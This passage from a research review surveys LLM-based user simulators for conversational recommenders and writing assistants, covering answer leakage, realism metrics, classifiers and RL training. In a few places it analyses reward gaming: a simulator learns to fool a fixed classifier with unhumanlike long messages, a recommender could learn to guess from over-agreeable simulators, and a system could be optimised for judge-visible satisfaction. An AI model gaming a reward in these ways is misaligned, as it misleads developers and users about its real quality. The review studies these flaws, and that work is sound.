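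The results above come from retraining all of a model's weights. When Surana and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, Llama scored 8.8% on ReDial, slightly worse than with no fine-tuning. Their most striking figure, a 208% improvement for Qwen2.5-1.5B, is a rise in Recall@1 on INSPIRED from 0.6% to 2.0%.

There is better evidence that turning reviews into requests helps. A simpler recommender, which relies on the training examples most similar to the request, had a Recall@10 on ReDial of 0.8% with the raw reviews and 19.5% with the generated requests.

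The naive examples also appeared more accurate when Surana and colleagues checked their film titles against a list of 9,944 known ones. The list included 92% of the films that GPT-4o had named in the naive examples, but only 77% of those in the examples from reviews. Some of the missing titles may be invented. Others are probably obscure or foreign films, whereas the naive method apparently produced mainly famous ones.

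The benefit depended on how many real conversations were available. INSPIRED has about 800 training conversations, and a system trained only on generated examples did better than one trained on these. Training on both worked better still. ReDial has about 8,000 training conversations, and adding generated examples to them slightly lowered the score. The two collections differ in ways other than size, so comparing them doesn't show at what size the benefit ends. A cleaner test would use increasingly large portions of ReDial, as Niu and colleagues did with MultiWOZ.

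### Extra answers for real conversations

If a viewer asks for "silly cop movies" and the human recommender suggests *Lethal Weapon*, Recall@10 counts only *Lethal Weapon* as correct, and a system trained on the conversation learns that *Police Academy* was wrong. In *Beyond Single Labels*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept the human conversations and generated more correct answers for them.

For each conversation, a text-matching model finds the 50 films whose descriptions fit it best. Many will resemble the request without satisfying it, so a second model scores each film from 0 to 4, and only those above 3.5 become labels. The second model is a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 trained on GPT-4o-mini's ratings of five films per conversation. For the request above, the additions include *Police Academy*, *21 Jump Street* and *The Other Guys*. This process added 377,313 pairs of conversation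 and film to the 29,810 in ReDial's training set.

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 and two older recommenders built on small language models, BARCOR and UniCRS, first on the generated labels and then on the real ones. Recall@10 on ReDial rose from 17.3% to 21.3% for BARCOR, from 19.6% to 20.9% for UniCRS and from 20.7% to 22.4% for Llama 2. The largest gain was on INSPIRED, where Llama 2 went from 11.7% to 28.3%, though with only 161 test cases. Xu and colleagues prepared their test data separately, so these scores aren't comparable with those of Surana and colleagues.

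The recommenders did worse with generated labels, alone or mixed with real ones, than with real labels alone. BARCOR scored 12.6% with generated labels alone, 13.1% with a mixture and 17.3% with real labels alone. The other two systems followed the same pattern. Generated labels indicate which films match a description, but real ones also reflect which films people tend to mention together. In the mixture, generated labels outnumber real ones by about thirteen to one, which presumably obscures this information. That might also be why Surana and colleagues saw no benefit on ReDial, since they too mixed real and generated data.

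Removing the filter for false positives hurt UniCRS more than BARCOR. Without it, UniCRS fell to 18.3%, below its score with no generated labels. BARCOR stayed at 21.2%, although its first suggestion was right less often. The drop for UniCRS shows that a fault in generated data can pass into a trained recommender, and the final stage of training on real labels did not undo it. The filter can't remove mistakes that the scorer has learned from GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4's relevance ratings had a correlation of 0.7 with people's on 625 pairs of conversation and film, which is good but leaves room for such mistakes.

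### Simulated viewers who know the answer

Xu and colleagues also tested their systems with iEvaLM, a prompted simulator that plays the viewer. In these tests, the extra labels raised BARCOR's Recall@10 on ReDial by 21 points, from 23.7% to 44.7%, compared with four points on the recorded conversations. They attribute the larger gain to iEvaLM's simulated viewers describing what they want in much more detail than real viewers do, which suits a system trained to match descriptions.

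The detail in these conversations comes from the target films, whose titles iEvaLM gives the simulator as its preferences. In one conversation, the simulated viewer wants something like *Super Troopers*, turns down *Bridesmaids* and asks for a group of misfits in a challenging environment. After *Superbad*, it asks for a buddy-cop film with training scenes, and after *Rush Hour*, for "a group of recruits learning the ropes". It is almost certainly describing the plot of the target film *Police Academy*, which a real person with the same opening request had accepted. A real viewer would not yet have thought of that film when making these requests.

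This fault is called answer leakage. In its plainest form, the simulated viewer names the film, and the recommender only has to repeat the title. In *How Reliable is Your Simulator?*, Zhu, Huang and Sang (2024) measured how much such leaks had inflated the published scores. They found leaked titles in the simulator's replies and in the human conversations that iEvaLM starts from, which sometimes already mentioned the target film. They then excluded every conversation in which a leak had helped the recommender succeed. The table gives Recall@10 before and after these exclusions, for ReDial and for the film conversations in a second collection, OpenDialKG.

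| Recommender | ReDial, all | ReDial, leaks removed | OpenDialKG, all | OpenDialKG, leaks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBRD | 22.9 | 14.3 | 46.9 | 22.7 |
| BARCOR | 19.0 | 18.7 | 41.2 | 30.1 |
| UniCRS | 45.4 | 24.5 | 49.4 | 31.6 |
| ChatGPT | 53.9 | 27.1 | 77.4 | 55.2 |

UniCRS and ChatGPT lost about half their score on ReDial, mostly because of the simulator's replies. On OpenDialKG, the recorded openings caused most of the loss, and changing the simulator cannot fix that.

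The leaks also moved KBRD, which uses a database of facts about films, from below BARCOR to above it in the ranking. This reversal is less firm than Zhu and colleagues suggest, because on ReDial KBRD still led without the leaks when they counted the first 50 suggestions instead of the first ten.

Leaving out the leaked successes probably makes the recommenders look worse than they are. If a system would have found the film anyway, the conversation still disappears from the count, while conversations in which a leak didn't help remain. Results with a second simulator support this suspicion. Zhu and colleagues built one, SimpleUserSim, that knows the target film's attributes but not its title. With it, ChatGPT scored 49.0% on ReDial, close to its original 53.9%, whereas UniCRS scored only 28.4%. UniCRS had evidently depended on the leaks far more than ChatGPT had. (SimpleUserSim also handles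 small talk differently, which may have helped ChatGPT.)

Withholding the title reduced the leaks but didn't end them. A language model that has the name of the target film's director may list the director's best-known works, including the target. It can also describe the plot, as in the *Police Academy* conversation, and a search for leaked titles would miss that. The simulator in *Stop Playing the Guessing Game!* (2025) has no target film, and its users discover what they want as they talk.

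### What simulated viewers mention, like and accept

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Generative User Simulators for Conversational Recommendation* (Yoon, He and colleagues, 2024) compared prompted simulators with records of real viewers on five tasks: naming films, stating whether they liked a film, commenting on a film, asking for a recommendation, and reacting to a recommendation. The simulators ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and text-davinci-003, all long superseded.

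Simulated users differed most from real ones in their choice of films. Yoon and colleagues measured variety by entropy, which was 12.61 for people reviewing films on IMDb and 5.29 for GPT-4 when its prompt gave only a title and surname, such as "Ms. Guzman". An entropy of $H$ corresponds to an even choice among $2^H$ films, so the reviewers' choices were about as varied as even draws from 6,250 films, and GPT-4's as even draws from 39. The simulators strongly preferred popular films. Showing GPT-4 ten films that a real person had reviewed raised its figure from 39 to about 385.

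Nair, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems*, found that such a history can also cause a leak, because simulators repeated titles from it almost every time. Replacing the list of films with a short description of the person's taste stopped the repetition and raised variety to nearly the human level.

For the second task, Yoon and colleagues asked 100 simulated viewers per film whether they had liked it. Among well-known films, the share of GPT-4's viewers who answered yes correlated at only 0.24 with the film's average rating from real people. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the prompt also stated how picky each viewer was. Viewers played by text-davinci-003 liked every well-known film.

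The simulators' requests were vaguer than people's. Even short requests from real viewers named a subject, such as "Rock climbing movies" or "Movies about redemption", while GPT-3.5 wrote "Need movie recs!!" GPT-4 scored 23% below people on a measure of how much whole requests differ from one another. A recommender trained on such requests would have few examples that point to a small set of films.

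The evidence on whether simulated viewers accept too many suggestions is mixed. Nair and colleagues state that simulators accept most film suggestions whatever their stated preferences, while real users reject nearly half. They did not measure this themselves but cite Yoon and colleagues and an older study. The feedback task of Yoon and colleagues tests whether a simulator can tell a film that someone recommended in reply to a request from a randomly chosen one, so it doesn't establish a human rejection rate either. GPT-3.5 accepted an unsuitable film in only 3% of its reactions, compared with 35% for text-davinci-003. GPT-3.5's comments on films were also almost entirely positive, so a simulator can praise nearly every film it discusses and still reject bad suggestions.

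Nair and colleagues measured the tone of comments on films. Those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a sentiment entropy of zero, meaning that they all had the same tone, compared with 1.277 for people. Comments from Llama 3.3 varied slightly more than people's did. In an earlier study, Yoon and colleagues measured 1.11 for GPT-4, close to their human figure of 1.19. Language models therefore don't always praise films uniformly, and even GPT-4's tone varies with the prompt and the set-up.

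The instructions probably affect acceptance in the same way. In *Concept* (2024), a simulated viewer was instructed to keep asking whether a film matched its preferences, and two people who checked its behaviour found that it accepted clearly unsuitable films in 7.44% of cases. By contrast, *CustomerSim* (2026) describes simulated shoppers that frequently accept products that violate their explicit requirements, and further training only partly corrected this. To find out how often real people refuse, researchers need recordings of people receiving bad suggestions. Meshi, Balog and colleagues collected such recordings for clothes in *ConvApparel*.

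### Which faults reach the trained recommender

Xu and colleagues tested directly whether popularity bias transfers. They used the text-matching model to propose films for one set of extra labels, and a recommender already trained on ReDial to propose films for another. Like most such systems, this recommender favoured popular films. The same scorer filtered both sets, and training followed the same two stages.

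For BARCOR, the two sets were almost equal in size, but the text-matching labels covered 98% of the films and the recommender's labels only 51%. Xu and colleagues then examined results for films that people had mentioned fewer than four times. BARCOR placed the correct film among its first 50 suggestions in 8.7% of cases after training on the text-matching labels and in 3.5% after training on the recommender's labels. The figures were 9.8% and 6.0% for UniCRS, and 9.4% and 7.8% for Llama 2. The recommender's labels had passed the relevance filter, so the problem was the films missing from the set, which checking labels one by one could not have revealed.

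In this experiment the bias came from a recommender trained on human conversations, not from a language model playing a viewer. A simulated viewer who mentions only 39 films might well cause the same harm, but that is an inference.

In the study by Surana and colleagues, between 54% and 62% of the films that Fisher selection picked were from the less-reviewed half of the catalogue, compared with about 47% for random selection. The trained system's first five suggestions on ReDial then included 1,188 different films instead of 1,030. But its Recall@5 for the rarest films rose only from 3.7% to 4.4%, and on INSPIRED it fell from 3.1% to 2.6%. A likely reason is that the obscure film influences only the generated request, while GPT-4o chooses the 20 answers. More varied requests from simulated viewers may do little to improve recommendations of rare films if the same model keeps supplying the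 answers.

According to the survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), language models often favour popular items less than traditional recommenders do, but can also amplify popularity bias. In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) studied non-conversational recommenders that retrain on the results of their own suggestions, and found that components based on language models can amplify this bias. By default, their simulation assumes that users consume every recommended item, which is the most extreme form of over-acceptance and makes it easy for a bias to reinforce itself. Another setting replaces some of these items with ones that people actually chose.

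Zhu and colleagues showed only that answer leakage distorts evaluation, since they did not train any models on the leaking conversations. A recommender trained on conversations in which the viewer names the film could learn to repeat titles, or to keep suggesting films until the viewer gives the answer away. Human data carries a similar risk. In ReDial, the film marked as the right answer has sometimes already been mentioned in the conversation. Xu and colleagues removed these cases before training.

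The studies of film viewers also don't measure how over-acceptance affects training. As in the earlier booking example, the system could learn to guess from a simulator that accepts guesses, but only if it is rewarded when the simulated user agrees.

*SimRec* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping assistant whose training was designed to avoid both faults. The assistant learned by reinforcement learning with a simulated customer who knows what the product is for but not which product is the target. A separate program checks whether the assistant has found the target, so the assistant gets no reward for success when an agreeable customer accepts the wrong product. The program gives away the answer only if the target is still missing from the visible search results after two customer turns. It then inserts the target at a random position so that the assistant can practise choosing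 between products. It gives no credit for finding the inserted item through search, and it inserts nothing during testing.

With this training, the share of final recommendations that matched a target rose from 21.2% to 24.1% on one set of shopping requests. The assistant also learned to inspect products before recommending them and recovered more often after a rejection. It is unclear how much of the overall gain came from withholding the target, because the training also rewarded the assistant for good searches and for using its tools.

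## Simulated clothes shoppers compared with real ones

Meshi and colleagues at Google built a recommender that makes poor suggestions so they could record how people react. Their dataset, ConvApparel (February 2026), contains 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes and shoes by typing to a recommender. It answered each message with a short text and a row of up to 12 products.

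Meshi and colleagues randomly gave participants one of two recommenders. About 80% of the shopping tasks used a good one, a language model with a helpful prompt and a proper product search. The rest used a deliberately bad one. It was prompted to misread keywords slightly, ask about things the shopper hadn't mentioned and add irrelevant fun facts, and its search used only part of the information about each product. Participants knew that the system was a prototype and might perform poorly, but they weren't told that there were two versions.

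One real shopper asked the bad recommender for weightlifting shoes with a raised heel. The recommender asked what kind of floor the shopper lifted on, then showed almost the same shoes as before. "I just said I need shoes with lifted heels," the shopper wrote, and gave up. A simulated shopper asked the same recommender for walking shoes to travel in, and the recommender asked whether that meant shoes to wear or containers to pack shoes in. The simulated shopper never complained. It chose a pair, said it would walk in cities and had no colour in mind, and confirmed which listing it meant.

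After each conversation, participants reviewed it and ticked boxes for how they had felt at each turn. They reported satisfaction at 38% of turns with the good recommender and 23% with the bad one, and frustration at 6% and 16% respectively. The bad recommender was clearly worse, though most turns with it caused no reported frustration. Participants accepted its recommendations 10.8% less often, but this difference could be due to chance. Real customers may refuse more often because, unlike the participants, they spend their own money.

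### Three simulators and their averages

Meshi and colleagues compared three simulators based on Google's Gemini models. The prompted simulator had only instructions, including that real users are usually not wordy and that it should leave if it felt too annoyed. Before each message, the example-based simulator also looked up the three recorded conversations most similar to the current one and used them as examples. The fine-tuned simulator was trained on the recordings. Each simulator held 300 conversations with each recommender.

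The first check was whether the simulators' behaviour matched people's on 11 measures, such as the number of turns and how often the shopper accepted a product. For each measure, Meshi and colleagues computed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{sim}}(x) - F_{\text{human}}(x) \right|,$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of cases with a value of $x$ or less. $D$ is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For the number of turns with the good recommender, it was 0.79 for the prompted simulator, 0.62 for the fine-tuned one and 0.34 for the example-based one. Between two random groups of 300 human conversations it was only 0.03.

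A measure's value of $D$ shows how well it separates human from simulated conversations. Given equal numbers of each, someone who used only that measure and chose the best cut-off would sort a share $(1+D)/2$ of them correctly. Using the number of turns, they would tell the prompted simulator from people about 90% of the time, the fine-tuned one 81% and the example-based one 67%.

The example-based simulator came closer to people than the prompted one did on nine of the 11 measures, and the fine-tuned simulator, which also used human data, did so on eight. But a simulator can match people's averages because of a fault. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged a simulator to see which measures would detect the damage. The undamaged simulator talked for longer than real users do. When they forced it to end conversations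 too early, its conversation lengths and mix of actions moved closer to people's, so its realism scores on those two measures rose.

### A classifier that is almost never fooled

A second check can find differences that nobody thought to measure. Meshi and colleagues trained a small Gemini model to tell human conversations from simulated ones. On conversations it had not seen, it was right 99% of the time. It gave simulated conversations an average 0.4% chance of being human, whichever simulator had produced them. Before training, the same model was right 57% of the time, barely better than always answering "human".

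The differences were plain enough that even a much cruder program, which considered only which words and pairs of words occurred, reached 92% in telling simulated shoppers from real ones. Meshi and colleagues mention that flawless grammar and overly predictable turn-taking give away even the fine-tuned simulator.

The prompted simulator was less realistic than the fine-tuned one. A classifier trained only on the prompted simulator recognised just 4% of the fine-tuned simulator's conversations as simulated, while one trained only on the fine-tuned simulator recognised 96% of the prompted simulator's. Apparently both simulators produce some faint artefacts, and the prompted one also produces obvious ones that the fine-tuned one lacks.

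Other studies also find that simulators are easy to detect. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) used a simple linear classifier to tell real users from ones simulated by 14 general-purpose models. GPT-5.4 was the hardest to detect, but the classifier was still right for 95% of coding conversations and 97% of writing conversations.

People are far worse than classifiers at telling simulated conversations from real ones. In *PersonaForge* (2026), annotators judged 51.6% of 64 transcripts correctly, no better than chance. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) tested both people and a classifier on the same simulator, a small model (half a billion parameters) they had fine-tuned on a telecommunications company's support chats. Sixteen volunteers who compared pairs of conversations found the simulated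 ones about as realistic as the real ones. The classifier identified 97.7% of whole conversations correctly, but only 77.9% when judging a single customer message in a real conversation.

Small differences presumably add up over a conversation, and these chats averaged 20 turns. But when the classifier saw whole conversations, it may partly have been detecting the support agent, which was played by the same model as the simulated user. Gul and colleagues found that including the assistant's replies made simulated conversations perfectly detectable, because the assistants in the real and simulated sets wrote in different styles. High accuracy therefore isn't always good evidence about the simulated user. This is less of a worry for ConvApparel, where people and simulators talked to the same two recommenders.

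### Reactions to a recommender the simulator had not met

Training changes the recommender, so a simulator used for training will soon face behaviour that nobody in the recordings faced. Meshi and colleagues' third check, counterfactual validation, tests whether a simulator can handle this. They gave the example-based and fine-tuned simulators human data from the good recommender only, then had them talk to the bad one. The simulators' reactions can be compared with the recorded reactions of real people to the bad recommender. The table gives $D$ for five of the 11 measures, and lower values mean the simulator is closer to people.

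| Behaviour with the bad recommender | Prompted | Example-based, good service only | Fine-tuned, good service only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Words written by the shopper | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Statements of preference | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Acceptances | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Greetings and thanks | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

The prompted simulator was the furthest from real shoppers on nearly every measure except greetings and thanks. Its instructions told it to become more negative if it made no progress, but Meshi and colleagues report that it stayed unnaturally polite and patient. The clearest example is statements of preference, for which $D$ was only 0.25 with the good recommender but 0.84 with the bad one. This is probably because the prompted shopper keeps answering the bad recommender's endless questions.

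The reverse experiment gave a similar result. On nine of the 11 measures, an example-based simulator with data only from the bad recommender matched people's behaviour with the good recommender more closely than the prompted simulator did.

It is less clear which way of using human data works best. Meshi and colleagues write that the example-based simulator generalised better to the bad recommender than the fine-tuned one, but by their reported values the fine-tuned one did better on eight of 11 measures. The simulator fine-tuned only on recordings of good service also matched people's reactions to bad service better than the one fine-tuned on all the recordings, again on eight measures. It is hard to see why leaving out the relevant data should help. Chance variation in training may explain differences of this size, though not the much larger gaps between the fine-tuned and prompted simulators.

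There is also a gap in the method. $D$ compares how simulated and real shoppers behave with the bad recommender, not how much their behaviour changes when the service gets worse. A simulated shopper who is always curt would resemble annoyed people without reacting to anything. Zhou and colleagues measure the reaction itself, as

$$\Delta = P(\text{negative reply} \mid \text{agent error}) - P(\text{negative reply} \mid \text{no error}),$$

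and compare its value for simulated users with its value for real ones. Meshi and colleagues do show that frustration rose and acceptances fell when the simulators with human data moved to the bad recommender. But simulated shoppers can't tick boxes about their feelings, so an LLM judge had to estimate the frustration.

### What shoppers felt and what judges saw

Because the real shoppers had reported their own feelings, Meshi and colleagues could check how well an LLM judge estimated them. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs of cases that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1. Between the LLM judge and the shoppers, $\tau$ was about 0.17 for both satisfaction and frustration. Ignoring ties, the judge and the shoppers agreed on which of two cases was more satisfying about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for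 guessing.

Human observers who read the same conversations did no better, with 0.16 for satisfaction and 0.12 for frustration. Yet the judge and the observers agreed fairly well with each other (0.58 and 0.49). The problem therefore seems to be that shoppers reveal little of what they feel in the text. The judge correctly rated the good recommender as more satisfying, but it exaggerated the difference.

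A judge like this may be adequate for comparing groups of conversations, but it is riskier as a source of reward. A recommender trained on its satisfaction scores would learn to produce conversations that look satisfying to a reader. Based on the shoppers' own reports, how satisfying a conversation looks seems only loosely related to how satisfied the shopper is.

### Whether realism is the right target

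All three checks assume that a good simulator is one that behaves like people. Bernard and Balog argue that the target depends on the use. In their account, a simulator for training should have a policy $\pi_{U^*}$ as similar as possible to the policy $\pi_U$ of real users. A simulator for evaluation has a different job, which is to predict how well a system will perform:

$$\left| M(CA, U) - M(CA, U^{*}) \right| \le \varepsilon.$$

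Here $M$ is a score such as the success rate, $CA$ is the conversational agent, $U$ and $U^*$ are the real and simulated users, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error the developer will tolerate.

A simulator can match the real success rate without behaving like real users, because its errors can cancel. For example, a simulated shopper who is too patient and also too picky may succeed as often as real shoppers do. Bernard and Balog tested this with five sets of recorded dialogues, on topics from bus timetables to online shopping. For each set, they ranked four simulators by how similar they were to the real users and by how accurately they predicted the success rate. In six of ten comparisons, the two rankings disagreed more than they agreed. For one agent, one simulator scored better than another on both similarity measures, but its predicted success rate was off by 80 percentage points,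 compared with 20 for the other.

This evidence is weak. Four of the five collections didn't record whether users had succeeded, so success had to be estimated using a formula with somewhat arbitrary weights. The two measures of similarity also barely agreed. Zhou and colleagues offer better support from 351 real work sessions in which users and agents made things like web apps and games. They tried six simulators, and the one that behaved most like the real users was not the one that best reproduced the ranking of agents based on those users' reactions.

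Bernard and Balog's claim about training is more doubtful, and they didn't train any system to test it. Shi and colleagues' restaurant simulators whose output read best didn't train the best systems, and neither did Ai and colleagues' realistic simulated student. These results suggest that a simulator for training needs some kinds of realism much more than others.

A classifier trained to distinguish simulated shoppers from real ones cannot show whether the differences it detects affect what a recommender learns. Suppose a simulated shopper behaves exactly like a real one but ends every message with a full stop, which real shoppers never do. The classifier would be right every time by checking for the full stop, but a recommender that ignores punctuation would learn exactly what it would have learned from real shoppers.

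The opposite case, in which a classifier misses a fault that harms training, is more worrying. In the earlier booking example, the simulated traveller accepts a guessed train far too readily, but behaves like a real one after two questions. If the current system always asks its two questions, simulated and real conversations are identical, and no classifier can do better than chance. The system then learns to guess during reinforcement learning, and does much worse with real travellers. Counterfactual validation could catch this fault, but only if the tester thinks to try a system that guesses.

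What a developer needs to know is how much real users lose because the system trained with a simulator:

$$\text{loss} = J_U(\pi^{*}_{U}) - J_U(\pi^{*}_{U^{*}}),$$

where $J_U$ is the average score with real users, $\pi^{*}_{U}$ is the best policy for them and $\pi^{*}_{U^*}$ is the best policy for the simulator. The loss is zero in the full-stop example and 11 points in the booking example, the reverse of what the classifier would suggest.

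Real simulators can also be useful for training even when a classifier can tell them from people. Gul and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each simulator they studied. The classifier for one fine-tuned simulator gave it an average probability of 10.7% of being a real user, compared with 96.4% for real users. Yet *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* found in a direct test that people preferred an assistant trained with a simulator of this kind.

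When Gul and colleagues rewarded a simulator for fooling a fixed classifier, it learned within 75 training steps to write much longer messages in fewer turns, which fooled that classifier but did not resemble people. Retraining the classifier every 25 steps worked better, but the finished simulator was still easier for its own dedicated classifier to detect than the version they had started from (9.4% against 25.3%). It did convey more of what the user wanted, 88% of the points instead of 76%.

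Realism still matters. Zhou and colleagues point out that a simulated user can sound natural while approving broken work. Impatience, refusals and complaints change which reply is best, so a simulator that lacks them is more likely to do harm than one that spells unrealistically well. Counterfactual validation tests for the kind of difference that matters most, and the prompted shopper did badly on it.

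But Meshi and colleagues did not train a recommender with any of their simulators, so it remains unknown how realistic a simulator has to be for training, or whether the fine-tuned shopper would produce a better recommender than the prompted one. *MIMESIS* (2026) proposes judging simulators both by their fidelity to people and by how well systems trained with them transfer to other users. Its transfer tests used nine unfamiliar simulators, so they don't show how a recommender trained this way would do with a real shopper like the one who wanted a raised heel.

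## Writing assistants trained with role-played and learned users

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (May 2026), Joseph Suh and colleagues tested whether training with a more lifelike simulated user produces a better assistant. They trained copies of one general-purpose assistant, changing only the simulated user, and had 283 people compare the resulting assistants.

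### Four simulated users

The four simulators all ran on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Their goals came from WildChat, a collection of recorded conversations between people and ChatGPT. A language model summarised what the person in each conversation wanted, such as converting a website into a PDF. The simulated user saw this summary, but the assistant did not.

Three of the simulators were prompted. The basic one wrote every message, including the first. Its instructions asked for vague early requests, little effort and occasional mistakes. Suh and colleagues describe this design as the most common in earlier work. The real-opening simulator started with the first message from the recording and wrote the rest. The persona simulator did the same but also drew a set of instructions at random for each conversation, which could make it impatient, careless about typing or prone to asking side questions.

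The fourth simulator was fine-tuned on 268,636 WildChat conversations, using the method that Naous and colleagues had introduced with their simulator UserLM. In one of these conversations, a person asks for help making a website into a PDF, gets a list of steps, writes "Can you do that for me?" and leaves after learning that the assistant can't. From this recording the simulator learns to produce the request, the follow-up question and the marker for leaving. A conversation with $K$ user messages therefore gives it $K+1$ things to learn, and training reduces

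$$-\sum_{t=1}^{K+1} \log P(u_t \mid I, u_1, a_1, \ldots, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1}),$$

where $I$ is the summary of the goal, $a_t$ is an assistant's reply and $u_t$ is a user's message, with the marker as the last one.

Naous and colleagues found that user simulators were better when trained from a raw language model than from one already trained as an assistant. Suh and colleagues started from an assistant, so their simulator may not be the best of its kind. Like two of the prompted simulators, it opened each practice conversation with the real first message. It tended to repeat itself, and the program regenerated its message when it did.

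### Practice for a judged score

The trained assistant was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with 3 billion parameters. Each training conversation ended when the simulated user left or after five user messages; 91% of WildChat conversations are no longer than that. Two LLM judges then scored the conversation from 0 to 10 for how well the assistant met the user's goal, how useful it was and how clearly it wrote. The judges saw the summary of the goal, so they could consider whether the assistant had worked out what the user wanted. The reward was the average of their scores.

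The learning method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares several attempts at the same task. The assistant held five conversations from each starting point, and in the method's usual form each one then gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_5)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_5)},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward. If the five rewards are 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8, the best conversation has an advantage of about 1.6, the worst about −1.6 and the others zero. Training makes the replies in the best conversation more probable and those in the worst less so. With the persona simulator, all five conversations used the same persona. Otherwise the assistant would have earned a higher advantage just for meeting an easier user.

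Each training run took about three days and 100,000 simulated conversations. Suh and colleagues did one run per simulator, so luck could have affected the results, as it clearly did for the restaurant policies of 2018. When they repeated the main comparison with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, the four simulators ranked in the same order, which would happen by luck alone only one time in 24.

### What people preferred

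The 283 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants. The researchers randomly assigned each person to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, and each person chose a topic from a list. In each of at least five turns, participants wrote a message, read replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, picked the better reply and explained why. The conversation then continued from that reply.

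The assistant trained with the basic prompted user won 50.6% of these comparisons against the untrained assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so any benefit from that training was too small for this study to detect. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1% against the untrained assistant (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% against the one trained with the basic prompted user (53.4% to 61.1%).

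In this format, both assistants answer the same history, which includes replies from each of them, so neither is tested over a whole conversation. If one asks a useful question early, both benefit from the answer. The study therefore probably understates the value of any skill whose benefits appear over several turns.

Length alone hardly explains the result, though some participants may have preferred longer replies. One chose the assistant trained with the basic user because its letter was "slightly longer", while another chose the untrained assistant for being "straight to the point". The judges were told to give the top score only to thorough answers, which could have pushed every trained assistant towards longer replies, and Suh and colleagues report no comparison with length held constant. However, the assistant trained with the basic user only tied with the untrained one, even though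 participants praised its thoroughness and complete drafts. They often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user as more personal and more aware of the context, and some thought it wrote too much.

### Results on recorded requests

A second test used WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult WildChat conversations that Suh and colleagues kept out of training. The assistant reads a real conversation up to the user's last message and writes the next reply. Three LLM judges that gave no rewards in training check the reply against about 11 requirements written for that conversation. When two assistants are compared, the one that meets more requirements wins.

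| Assistant trained with | Requirements met | Wins against the untrained assistant | Wins by the fine-tuned user's assistant against this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulated user | 51.1% | – | 68.4% |
| Basic prompted user | 53.6% | 55.4% | 63.9% |
| Prompted user with real opening | 56.6% | 59.9% | 60.0% |
| Prompted user with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% | 58.5% |
| Fine-tuned user | 61.5% | 68.4% | – |

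The margin of error for the wins is just under three percentage points, so every trained assistant beat the untrained one.

Of the assistants trained with prompted users, people evaluated only the one trained with the weakest user. Against the fine-tuned user's assistant, it fell 7 points short of an even split with people, about half its 14-point shortfall on WildBench. If the same ratio held for the assistant trained with the persona simulator, people would prefer the fine-tuned user's assistant in only about 54% of comparisons, a difference that a study of this size could easily miss. The human result is good evidence against the basic prompted user, but it doesn't show that people would notice a difference if the user were carefully prompted.

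The simulator's effect also appears to depend on the task. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user met more requirements than the one trained with the basic user, by 12.9 points in creative writing, 11.8 in role-playing and 10.2 in editing, but there was no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that maths and coding tasks usually have a right answer, so success depends mainly on whether the assistant can solve the problem. They chose writing for the human study because most people can judge it and because it avoids private material such as personal emails, but it is also where the simulator appears to matter most.

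A finer breakdown of the requirements fits that explanation. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user improved most over the untrained assistant on neutrality and cultural sensitivity, on specific detail and on clarity. It did not improve significantly on numerical accuracy, correct code or keeping to a requested length and format. Training with a better simulated user apparently improved how the assistant wrote for people, but not its ability to solve problems.

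Both assistants in these experiments were very small Qwen models. Some participants complained that the untrained one lost track of details from earlier turns. A much stronger assistant may not have that weakness, so it may gain less from training with the simulated user.

### Real messages or realistic practice

In the human study, the fine-tuned simulator differed from the basic one both in having learned from real users and in opening with a real message instead of an invented one. The real-opening simulator helps separate these effects. On WildBench, replacing invented openings with real ones raised the share of requirements met by 3.0 points, and replacing prompted follow-ups with fine-tuned ones raised it by another 4.9. Real openings therefore account for nearly two-fifths of the difference, and a developer can use them without training a simulator.

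Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulated user. They gave it the beginnings of real WildChat conversations, and the same judges scored its next reply to each. It met 61.0% of the requirements on WildBench, against 61.5% for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user, and each won about half of their direct comparisons.

Both methods need recorded conversations, and on WildBench using the recordings directly worked as well as turning them into a simulated user first, which weakens the case for simulation. Suh and colleagues point out that WildBench favours the direct method, because its task is exactly the one that the directly trained assistant practised. Its scoring also can't give an assistant credit for asking a good question two turns earlier. In live conversations with five simulators, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored higher by only 0.9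 to 2.2 points out of 100. People never compared the two assistants, though that would be the most useful comparison for a developer who already has recordings.

### Meeting unfamiliar simulated users

Suh and colleagues also used the simulators in a cross-simulator test. They added a fifth simulator, fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations in which people mostly talked to newer models. The table shows the average score from the two judges used in training, rescaled to 0–100.

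| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with basic user | Trained with real-opening user | Trained with persona user | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
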